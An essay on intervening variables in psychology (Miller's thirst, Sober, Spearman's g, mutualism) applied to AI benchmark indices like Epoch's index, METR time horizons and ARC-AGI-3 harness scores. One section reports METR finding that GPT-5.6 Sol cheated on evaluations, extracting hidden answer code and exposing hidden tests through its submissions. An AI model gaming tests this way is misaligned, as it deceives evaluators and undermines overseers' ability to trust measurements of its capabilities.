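In 1959 Neal Miller used thirst to explain when an intervening variable is worth having. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, by feeding it dry food or by injecting it with salt solution. They can measure how fast the rat presses a bar for water, how much it drinks, or how much bitter quinine the water must contain before the rat refuses to drink. Connecting every cause directly to every measure takes nine links. If all the causes act through one variable, "thirst", six links are enough, three into thirst and three out of it.

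Linking each of *m* causes directly to each of *n* measures takes *m* × *n* links, while linking them all through thirst takes *m* + *n*. With two causes and two measures, both arrangements take four links, so adding thirst doesn't reduce the number. With ten of each, it reduces the number from a hundred to twenty.

The six-arrow diagram rules out some results that the nine-arrow diagram allows. If the six-arrow diagram is correct and salt makes rats press the bar faster than dry food does, then salt must also make them drink more and tolerate more quinine. The argument for thirst depends on whether rats behave this way. Having fewer arrows is by itself no better a reason than the one Tolman gave for replacing thousands of tests with thirty, since a theorist can draw six arrows however the rats behave.

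Miller and his colleagues tested parts of it. In an experiment published in 1957, Miller, Sampliner and Woodrow gave thirsty rats water either by mouth or through a tube into the stomach, and measured the remaining thirst by drinking and by a learned response that brought water. Water in the stomach reduced thirst on both measures, and water by mouth reduced it more. The same year, Miller described experiments in which injecting a tiny amount of salt solution into cats' brains made them drink more and work harder for water, while injecting pure water had the opposite effects. In each case, the treatments ranked in the same order on both measures. This gives some support to a single variable, but six links with fixed strengths also require the sizes of the effects to match.

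Hunger was harder to treat as a single variable. In 1950 Miller, Bailey and Stevenson reported on rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. When food was freely available, these rats ate more than normal rats. But they pressed a bar less for food, and were more easily put off by quinine in the food or a heavy lid on the dish. They were hungrier than normal rats by one measure and less hungry by the others, which no single variable can explain if more of it always means more eating and more work for food. Someone who measured only eating would have concluded that the damage made rats hungrier, and expected them to work harder for food. Miller later recommended using a variety of measures when testing how drugs affect motivation.

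### What one variable rules out

The stricter demand has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that treatment *i* changes thirst by an amount *aᵢ*, and that each unit of thirst changes measure *j* by *bⱼ*. If every relation is a straight line and thirst is the only route from treatment to measure, the effect of the treatment on the measure is

effect of *i* on *j* = *aᵢ* × *bⱼ*

These invented results fit:

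| Treatment | Extra bar presses a minute | Extra millilitres drunk | Extra units of quinine accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry food | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Salt injection | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| A day without water | 6 | 12 | 3 |

Multiplying each value in *a* = (1, 2, 3) by each value in *b* = (2, 4, 1) produces the whole table. For instance, the day without water adds 3 units of thirst, and each unit adds 4 millilitres of drinking, for a total of 12 millilitres.

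One of the theorist's six numbers only sets the unit, since doubling every *a* and halving every *b* gives the same table. That leaves five free numbers for nine results, so the results must satisfy four constraints. In general, *m* treatments and *n* measures give (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) constraints. Two of each give one constraint, although Miller's count of links shows no saving in that case. With only one treatment or only one measure there are no constraints, so a single variable will fit any results.

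Checking the constraints requires no knowledge of thirst. For any two rows and two columns, the products of diagonally opposite entries must be equal. The four entries in the top left corner of the table give 2 × 8 = 4 × 4, and the products are also equal for every other choice of rows and columns.

Now suppose that rats deprived of water for a day drank only 7 extra millilitres instead of 12. For the first and last rows and the first two columns, the products are 2 × 7 = 14 and 4 × 6 = 24. The day without water is three times as strong as the dry food when judged by bar pressing or quinine, but only 1.75 times as strong when judged by drinking. No choice of *a* and *b* will produce this table. If the difference is too large to be explained by chance variation among the rats, one linear thirst variable isn't enough.

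The theorist could respond by adding a direct link from deprivation to drinking, with a strength of −5, or by adding a second variable. Two variables have eight free numbers, which leaves one constraint, and the altered table happens to satisfy it. Three variables can fit any table of this size, so if the theorist added a third, no result of this experiment could count against the theory.

One variable could still be enough if the relations are not straight lines. If the deprived rats had drunk 9 extra millilitres, the linear constraint would still fail, since 2 × 9 is 18, not 24. But drinking would still rise from row to row, as the other measures do, and the theorist could say that it levels off because a rat's stomach holds only so much. Miller found something like this with hunger. As rats went longer without food, the amount they ate levelled off, while their bar pressing and tolerance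 for quinine kept rising. With 7 millilitres this defence fails, because the deprived rats drink less than the salted ones while pressing more and accepting more quinine. The rats with brain damage broke the order in the same way. The theorist could still suppose that drinking first rises with thirst and then falls, but would need an independent reason to think so.

If the table passes, a single variable supports predictions about measures nobody has tried. Suppose that dry food makes rats run 5 centimetres a second faster towards water. Then salt should make them run 10 centimetres a second faster, and a day without water 15, so one experiment can take the place of three. Since 1 + 2 = 3, a rat that gets both dry food and salt should also be indistinguishable from one that has gone a day without water. These predictions could easily be wrong. Salt might slow rats down by making them feel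 ill, for example, and the nine results in the table can't rule that out. They show that one variable is enough for bar pressing, drinking and quinine, but extending it to running takes a further assumption.

### Sober's argument from two responses

In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner made an argument much like Wilson's against appealing to a rat's expectations. If an outside condition determines an inner state, and that state determines behaviour, we can directly study how behaviour depends on the condition. Learning about the inner state won't change that relation.

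The philosopher Elliott Sober grants this for a simple chain but not in general. His *Black box inference* (1998) proposes an empirical procedure for testing a model with an intervening variable against a model without one. He applied it to two psychological experiments, one on how conditioning spreads from one response to others and one on whether chimpanzees understand that others have minds. His *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018) explains that records of how often a stimulus leads to one response can't distinguish a chain with an inner variable from one without, but records of two responses may be able to. If the stimulus acts on both responses through one variable, the causal arrows fork at that variable, which can leave a pattern in the data that two direct arrows from the stimulus would not.

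Suppose that a stimulus puts an animal into some state on half of the trials. In that state, the animal makes each of two responses with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. Each response then occurs on half of the trials. Both occur together on

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

of them. If the stimulus instead produced each response directly and separately, both would occur on only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the trials. An observer who looked at either response alone would see the same 50 per cent under both accounts.

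The test works only if the state varies from trial to trial. If the stimulus always produced the state, each response would occur 90 per cent of the time and both together 81 per cent, the same as with two separate causes. Skinner is right that in this case, where the condition fully determines the inner state, the observer gains nothing from these data by adding the state.

Sober devised a test of whether chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see and know (mindreading) or only about what others do (behaviour-reading). The test, described in Andrews's *Snipping or Editing?* (2016), builds on two experiments by Alicia Melis and colleagues. Chimpanzees could steal food through an opaque or a transparent tunnel and, in a separate task, through a quiet or a noisy trapdoor. They overwhelmingly chose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor. Sober proposes giving each chimpanzee both tasks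 close together. If one belief about the competitor's mind guides both choices, a chimpanzee that gets one right should be more likely to get the other right. If it has learned two separate rules, one about opaque things and one about quiet things, success on one task should not change its odds of success on the other.

The proposal would be hard to carry out with animals that nearly always choose correctly. If they chose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor 95 per cent of the time each, separate rules would give both correct choices on 90.25 per cent of occasions, and the strongest possible connection would give both on 95 per cent. An experimenter would need many trials to tell these apart. A chimpanzee might also be more alert on some days, which would make the two successes occur together more often without any belief about the competitor.

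Andrews's main objection is that the shared variable might not be a mental idea. A chimpanzee could connect the tunnel and the trapdoor through the mental idea that the competitor might *notice*, but it could equally connect them through *detection*, in the sense in which litmus paper detects acid. A chimpanzee that had learned that it gets food when nothing detects it would choose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor, so its two choices would be correlated. The correlation would be evidence against the chimpanzee using two separate rules, but it wouldn't show that the chimpanzee thinks about minds.

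Andrews notes that some writers would accept any unifying variable of this kind as evidence of mindreading, but this answers the question only by weakening what "mindreading" means. We could accept that chimpanzees are mindreaders in this weak sense without knowing whether they distinguish a competitor with a false belief from an ignorant one.

### When fewer parameters predict better

There is another way to compare one variable with several, which doesn't require two responses from the same animal. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, borrows it from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A model with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, can always fit old data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, but some of that fit is to accidents that won't recur. Akaike proved that, under fairly general assumptions, one can estimate how well a model will predict new data by

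log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and the logarithm is the natural one.

Sober applies this to experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, in which a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The subordinate tended to go for food that an opaque barrier hid from the dominant, but showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. It also preferred food that had been put out while the dominant was away. In one model, the subordinate has separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and who was present, each with its own pair of probabilities for taking the food, which makes six parameters. In the other, all these circumstances produce a single belief about whether the dominant saw the food, so two parameters are enough.

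Because it has four more parameters, the six-parameter model gets the better score only if it makes the data more than e⁴ (about 55) times as probable as the two-parameter model does. Sober says that the two-parameter model may win, depending on the data. He also rejects the common rule that scientists should always prefer explanations with "lower" mental states, because a model with one sophisticated belief can have fewer parameters than a model with many simple ones.

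Sober assumes that the circumstances always produce the corresponding belief, so that the parameters can be estimated. Two responses to the same circumstances would then be uncorrelated under the fork. The evidence for one variable comes instead from similar behaviour in different circumstances, as in the thirst table.

Akaike's criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source as the old, such as further trials with barriers and hidden food. It doesn't estimate how well the model will predict what the subordinate does in a different kind of situation. Sober stresses that the aim is accurate prediction, not truth. When data are scarce, a model known to be false can predict better than the true one, because estimating the true model's extra parameters introduces more error than it removes.

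Critics doubt that the method helps with chimpanzees. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argue that a mindreader has to pick up the same visible cues as a behaviour-reader, so a behaviour-reader could succeed wherever a mindreader does. They call this the "logical problem". *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) maintains that Sober's use of model selection doesn't solve it, and proposes applying the same statistics to the models in the chimpanzees' own heads instead. A chimpanzee that represents others' behaviour with fewer parameters might predict it better, which would be a reason for mindreading to evolve. This seems a more promising use of parsimony, though the fact that an animal would benefit from an ability is only indirect evidence that it has the ability.

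Andrews adds that behaviour-readers need not use many separate rules. They could group barriers, turned backs and hiding behind rocks under one non-mental idea, a direct line of gaze. A model built on that idea could be as simple as the mindreading model, in which case counting parameters would give no reason to prefer either.

### Spearman's general factor

Miller could choose which rats went without water. Psychologists who study intelligence mostly can't set its causes, so they look for one variable in the correlations between tests. Charles Spearman began this in 1904, partly with school marks from about thirty boys at an English preparatory school. Boys who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others:

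| | Classics | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | .83 | | |
| English | .78 | .67 | |
| Mathematics | .70 | .67 | .64 |

Spearman proposed that a general factor, *g*, contributes to every subject, and that whatever else affects a mark is specific to that subject. If *g* correlates with subject *i* at *gᵢ*, then the correlation between two subjects is *gᵢ* × *gⱼ*. This is the same product as in the thirst table. For any four subjects, it follows that

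*r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ = *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃

because each side equals *g*₁*g*₂*g*₃*g*₄. Spearman and his followers called the differences between these products "tetrad differences", and required them to be zero apart from chance. Four subjects have six correlations and *g* has four free numbers, so there are two constraints. With three subjects there are three correlations and three free numbers, and the data can hardly ever refute a general factor.

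For the boys' marks, the products are .83 × .64 = .53, .78 × .67 = .52 and .70 × .67 = .47. These are close, so the marks are compatible with one factor. But with so few boys, each correlation could easily be off by .1, so the marks are also compatible with quite large departures from one factor. Later work with more tests found that similar tests, such as several vocabulary tests, correlate more strongly with each other than they would if *g* were the only factor they shared. Psychologists usually add narrower factors for these groups of tests and keep *g* as a more general factor above them.

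Spearman also suggested that *g* might be a kind of mental energy. This is an existence claim, and the tetrads give it very little support. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that correlations of the same form can arise without any general factor. In a simple version of his account, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random share of them. If two tests draw on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, they have a proportion *p*₁*p*₂ of all the elements in common on average, and their scores correlate at about √*p*₁ × √*p*₂. For example, tests that use 81 and 49 per cent of the elements correlate at .9 × .7 = .63. This has the same form as Spearman's product, with √*p* in place of *g*, so the tetrad differences are close to zero even though no element has to be involved in every test.

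### Positive correlations without a common cause

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different rival in 2006, called mutualism. Abilities such as vocabulary, memory and reasoning start out unrelated, but they help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary follows explanations more easily and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons better can work out more new words. Their equation for the growth of ability *i* is

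d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*

The sum runs over all the other abilities *j*. Here *xᵢ* is the present level of the ability, *aᵢ* is how fast it grows, and *Kᵢ* is the level it would reach alone. *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. When growth stops, the equation reduces to

*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*

So each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others.

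If a child has four abilities, each with a limit of 10, and every *M* is 0.1, all four settle at about 14.3, since 10 + 0.1 × 3 × 14.3 is about 14.3. If another child has a limit of 14 for vocabulary and 10 for the rest, vocabulary reaches about 18.4 and the other three abilities reach about 14.8, so the higher limit for vocabulary raises all four abilities.

Across many children whose limits are statistically independent and vary equally, this produces a correlation of about .27 between any two abilities. Because all the correlations are equal, all the tetrad products are equal too, and a single factor fits perfectly. But the model contains no quantity corresponding to *g*, one that varies between children and causes all four abilities. Each child's score on the general factor would be a useful index of how far the abilities had developed together, but it would be a mistake to look for its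 source in the child.

Tracking how people change over time can distinguish mutualism from a fixed general factor better than correlations at one time can. Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported in 2017 that among several hundred people aged 14 to 25, those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning over the following year or so, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism implies this pattern, whereas a fixed general factor gives no particular reason to expect it. The evidence for mutualism is suggestive at best, because good schools might improve both abilities in turn, and training one ability has often done little to improve others.

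A group's results can also hide differences between its members. In an experiment Sober discusses, Keith Jensen and colleagues pooled the choices of six chimpanzees and concluded that they didn't care whether another chimpanzee got food, although two of the six had shown possible signs of altruism. Similarly, Spearman's correlations describe how boys differ from one another, but they don't establish that the things one boy can do depend on one thing inside him.

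A good fit is evidence that the results vary along one dimension, meaning a single number captures most of the pattern. The same is true when one factor accounts for most of the differences between AI models' benchmark scores. The number might reflect one cause, many small causes that the tests share, or separate abilities that have grown together. In a thirsty rat, it could reflect two brain states that always rise in the same proportion, because their combined effect on each measure would still have the form *aᵢ* × *bⱼ*.

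A school can use the one dimension to estimate a boy's French mark from his other marks without knowing which of these accounts is right, if he resembles the boys whose marks supplied the correlations. But the school does need to know if it plans to improve his French by giving him extra English lessons. The lessons should help a little if the abilities support each other's growth. If the marks go together only because of a general factor, and the lessons leave that factor unchanged, his English may improve while his French does not.

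## AI scores, indices and time horizons

People who compare AI models also try to describe many results with one number. Some quote the percentage of correct answers on a single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, and METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Each of these measures can be checked against MacCorquodale and Meehl's three conditions for an intervening variable, which concern words, truth and grouping.

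### A percentage on one benchmark

A model that solves 150 of 200 problems has scored 75 per cent, provided the marking is right. That score records a single occasion, whereas an intervening variable summarises a general law. The law here would be that the model, with these prompts and tools, solves about three quarters of problems like these. If the 200 problems were a random sample from a large bank, the model's score on the whole bank would probably lie within six percentage points of 75. Benchmarks are seldom random samples of any larger set, so readers have to guess which other problems the law covers.

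Even the record of a model's answers depends on how they are marked. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, marked multiple-choice questions by counting the letter the model gave the highest probability as its answer. A model therefore never failed to answer, and could get half of the two-option questions right by guessing.

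*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a common definition of a benchmark, which says that people take the dataset and its metric to represent certain tasks or abilities. Calculating the score doesn't require that assumption. The paper introducing Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, states that high accuracy would demonstrate both expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions and cutting-edge scientific knowledge. The exam records performance on such questions, but that this performance demonstrates cutting-edge knowledge is a further claim.

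### How the Epoch index works

Models soon outgrow benchmarks, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common that is neither hopeless for the older one nor trivial for the newer one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way round this, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses for its index. They give each model *m* a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

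score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope sets how fast scores rise as capability increases.

They fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 per cent. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it would predict 3 and 65 per cent. Epoch rescales the capabilities for the index it publishes.

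A computer finds the values that come closest to the recorded scores, with a small penalty for large values. The 2025 analysis covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. After Ho and colleagues fix the zero point and the unit, 253 free numbers remain to fit 1,324 scores, so the equation could have fitted them badly. It fits them fairly well, accounting for about 81 per cent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

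As in the thirst table, one quantity per row multiplies one quantity per column, though here the products are differences in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If all the slopes are positive, a model that leads another on one benchmark must lead it on every other. This is not quite true of real models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which also uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe what a model can do, and say they chose it mainly for simplicity.

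In the equation, "capability" means only the number that fits best, so the index meets the condition about words as long as nobody adds to that meaning. Finding the number takes more than grouping terms, but it is still a calculation from recorded scores. The index meets the condition about truth less well. If Hull's equation had turned out false, habit strength would have been discarded too. The law behind the Epoch index holds only roughly, but the calculation still gives every model a capability score. When the fit is poor, the index is more like an average, which anyone can calculate whether or not the things averaged belong together.

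The index also covers more than the recorded results. Scores exist for about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of a model and a benchmark, and the equation predicts the rest. Someone who relies on one of these predictions trusts an untested law but needs no opinion about what happens inside the model.

Some features of the index come only from how people compile it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would give it about twice the weight. This could shift the models' capability scores without any model answering a question differently. Dividing a list of questions could not change a quantity inside the models.

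### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports its results in terms of how long tasks take people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR records how long people need for each task and how consistently the model completes it. It then fits a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50 per cent. It doesn't measure how long the model can work, and the model may need far less time than a person does.

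If the curve is logistic, the probability of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* sets how steeply the curve falls. On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, so (289/27)^*β* = 4, which makes *β* about 0.585. The rest of the curve follows:

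| Time people need | Implied success rate |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only about a third. Opus 4.5 would fail nearly three in ten one-hour tasks, which are well within its time horizon, and complete more than four in ten eight-hour tasks, which are well beyond it. The 40-hour figure is less reliable than the others because it extrapolates the curve to tasks much longer than most of those METR used.

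The time horizon can meet the 1948 conditions for an intervening variable, since human completion times and the model's successes are observable and the curve is a relation between them. But the relation holds for a particular set of tasks. The curve predicts the same success rate for all tasks that take people six hours, whether the time goes to correcting a program or deciding which experiment to run, though the model's actual results may differ between them.

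METR's update of November 2026 gives some reason to think this difference matters. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. In one task the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. These results don't make the older horizons wrong for the older tasks, but "a horizon of five hours" is incomplete without the kind of task, just as "a resistance of 6 ohms" is incomplete for a filament without its temperature.

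### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it revealed the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions.

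METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for marking cheating can change a model's time horizon more than twentyfold. If success rates fall gently as tasks get longer, a moderate difference in success rate becomes a large difference in hours. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four attempts in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if those attempts are left out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. With a curve as gentle as Opus 4.5's, its horizon would be about 2,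 8 and 34 hours respectively.

If "time horizon" is only a summary, all three figures can be correct. Each describes the same runs under a different rule, and people can choose the rule that suits their purpose. A company that wants working software would count an extracted answer as a failure. Someone who worries about models breaking into computer systems might be more interested in the runs with extracted answers.

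But the three figures can't all be equally good measures of one ability to do software work. Which is best depends on what Sol would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure is appropriate if Sol would have failed, counting it as success if Sol would have succeeded, and leaving the runs out if Sol would have done about as well as in its honest runs on tasks of similar length. The records don't show which is true, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it honestly. METR could remove the loopholes and run the tasks again, but it also thinks that the prompts and exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

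METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, partly for statistical reasons. Excluding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. But more runs would not have settled whether to count the cheating. METR's caution on that point makes sense only if "capabilities" means something about Sol for which the runs are evidence.

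METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This resembles Cronbach and Meehl's method of checking a doubtful test against other evidence that should be related to the same construct. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it assumes that Sol's results on different tests correlate roughly as earlier models' results did.

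### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. A model plays through a *harness*, a program that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines which parts of earlier turns it can still see. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives results from September 2026 under two harnesses. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes that Astra saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

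ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much reasoning it does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Scores differ by 45 points between settings with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 with the adapter. If one ability lay behind both columns, and more of it always meant a higher score, both columns should put the settings in the same order. But Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning under the Standard harness, and slightly lower under the adapter. This is only weak evidence against a single ability, because the adapter scores are so close to 100 per cent that the slight difference could easily be chance.

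Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, can both be correct because the test conditions differed. They are harder to interpret if ARC-AGI-3 is said to measure a single ability to learn unfamiliar rules. One view is that the Standard harness hides this ability by discarding the model's reasoning, as making a chess player forget her plan after every move would hide hers. Another is that deciding what to write down is part of learning, and that the adapter does some of this work for the model. Both views are sensible, but they concern different abilities, and the lower score is a poor measure of the first while the higher score is a poor measure of the second.

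OpenAI had argued for the first view in late July, about five weeks before it launched Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages after the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When the reasoning was kept and old material was condensed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI concluded that evaluations usually measure choices about settings, harnesses and prompts as well as the model. The company had an interest in the higher score, but its conclusion seems right, since a model cannot play without some harness. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

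ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to show how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

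Other people soon dropped the labels. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8, which The Next Web had also printed. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7. Astra was far ahead either way, but part of the gap in the popular comparison came from the harness rather than the model.

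### A general factor in benchmark scores

The Epoch index fits well enough to suggest that AI models have something like Spearman's *g*. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. The general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the values that a network learns in training. Ilić and Gignac discussed this factor as a possible "artificial general ability".

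Kearns suspected that such a factor mostly reflects model size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks, ranging from logical deduction to spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks about recalling the properties of listed objects correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and one about working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. The logarithm of model size accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

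Kearns then subtracted from each score the score predicted from the model's size, and the average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but among models of the same size, those that did well on one task still tended to do well on others.

He also fitted a model in which size influences several capabilities at once. Its three largest factors had 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation, so none dominated. He concluded that the general factor was "illusory" and best explained as a stand-in for size, but his own results cast some doubt on this. He had also transformed the scores to allow for S-shaped relations between capability and score, and without size in the model the transformed scores gave shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size hardly changed the shares.

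Even if model size explained all of the correlation among scores, a general ability could still exist. Among children aged six to twelve, reading and arithmetic scores rise together largely because older children do better at both, but the older children really can read better. Size might likewise give a model more of some general ability, or it might improve many separate abilities at once. Kearns acknowledges that his data cannot establish causation.

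Companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. Zhu analysed the scores of 96 configurations on twelve benchmarks, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. The leading factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the shared variation, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between configurations on that factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share to 59.6 per cent.

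Zhu had said in advance that a drop of 15 points would count as support for his hypothesis about release dates, and he reported the drop of 14.9 as a failure. The uncertainty matters more than the near miss, since the 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33. With each model counted once, the drop was 24.1 points. A general factor remained either way. As Zhu notes, removing the effect of date also removes real progress, because newer models have better data and training methods.

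Like the one Spearman found in schoolboys' scores, such a factor need not have a single cause. It could also arise from AI companies' choices about what to improve. If every company trains each new model harder on mathematics, coding and science, scores in all three will rise together even if nothing inside a model connects them.

### From a higher index to a more capable model

A rise in the Epoch index means that a model did better on the benchmarks, after allowing for their difficulty. People usually want to know something else, such as whether AI is speeding up its own development. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi sets out an argument that it is, based on a METR report on Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The argument is that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on the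 Epoch index about twice as fast as before, so capabilities are advancing about twice as fast, and AI's own work on AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

The doubling already depends on the choice of scale. Ho and colleagues found that their capability values track METR's horizons closely, with the relation

time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

If the horizon is in minutes, this gives GPT-4 about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. Suppose that *C* rises from 2.0 to 2.5 in one year and to 3.0 in the next. Progress is steady on the capability scale, but the corresponding horizon rises by about 88 minutes in the first year and 555 in the second, more than six times as much. Both descriptions fit the same scores. A writer who calls one of them the real speed of progress would need to explain why capability itself comes in those units.

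An apparent acceleration can also be due to chance. When Ho and colleagues generated artificial data with no acceleration, their method still found one 38 per cent of the time on average. A steeper line on the index therefore needs support from other evidence. For the later finding, METR also examined Anthropic directly, so the 38 per cent result doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

If "more capable" only means "higher on the index", then the next step, from the index to "capabilities", adds no claim that could be false. But the claim that AI's own work caused the acceleration is about what happened inside a company. The benchmark scores could be the same if that claim were false, since more computing power or better training data could also have raised them.

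Statements about ARC-AGI-3 made a similar shift from a result to an ability. On OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, then described a step change in its ability to solve "novel environments" and in how efficiently it learns to do so. He didn't mention that the result came from the Provider Adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch and suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, and pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

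Critics can make the same move in reverse. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's horizon overstates how long a research task AI can carry out. He cites internal OpenAI data from June to October 2026, in which the length of task that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that is right, it is strong evidence against using the chart to forecast research work, though it doesn't show that the curve was wrong for METR's own tasks.

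Both sides can therefore agree that the index rose but disagree about what follows. Saying that the model is now "more capable" may only rename the result. Predicting that it will do more of the research because it is more capable assumes that "capable" refers to something that research also depends on, and the benchmark scores alone don't establish that such a thing exists.

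## Reasoning, understanding and other capability words

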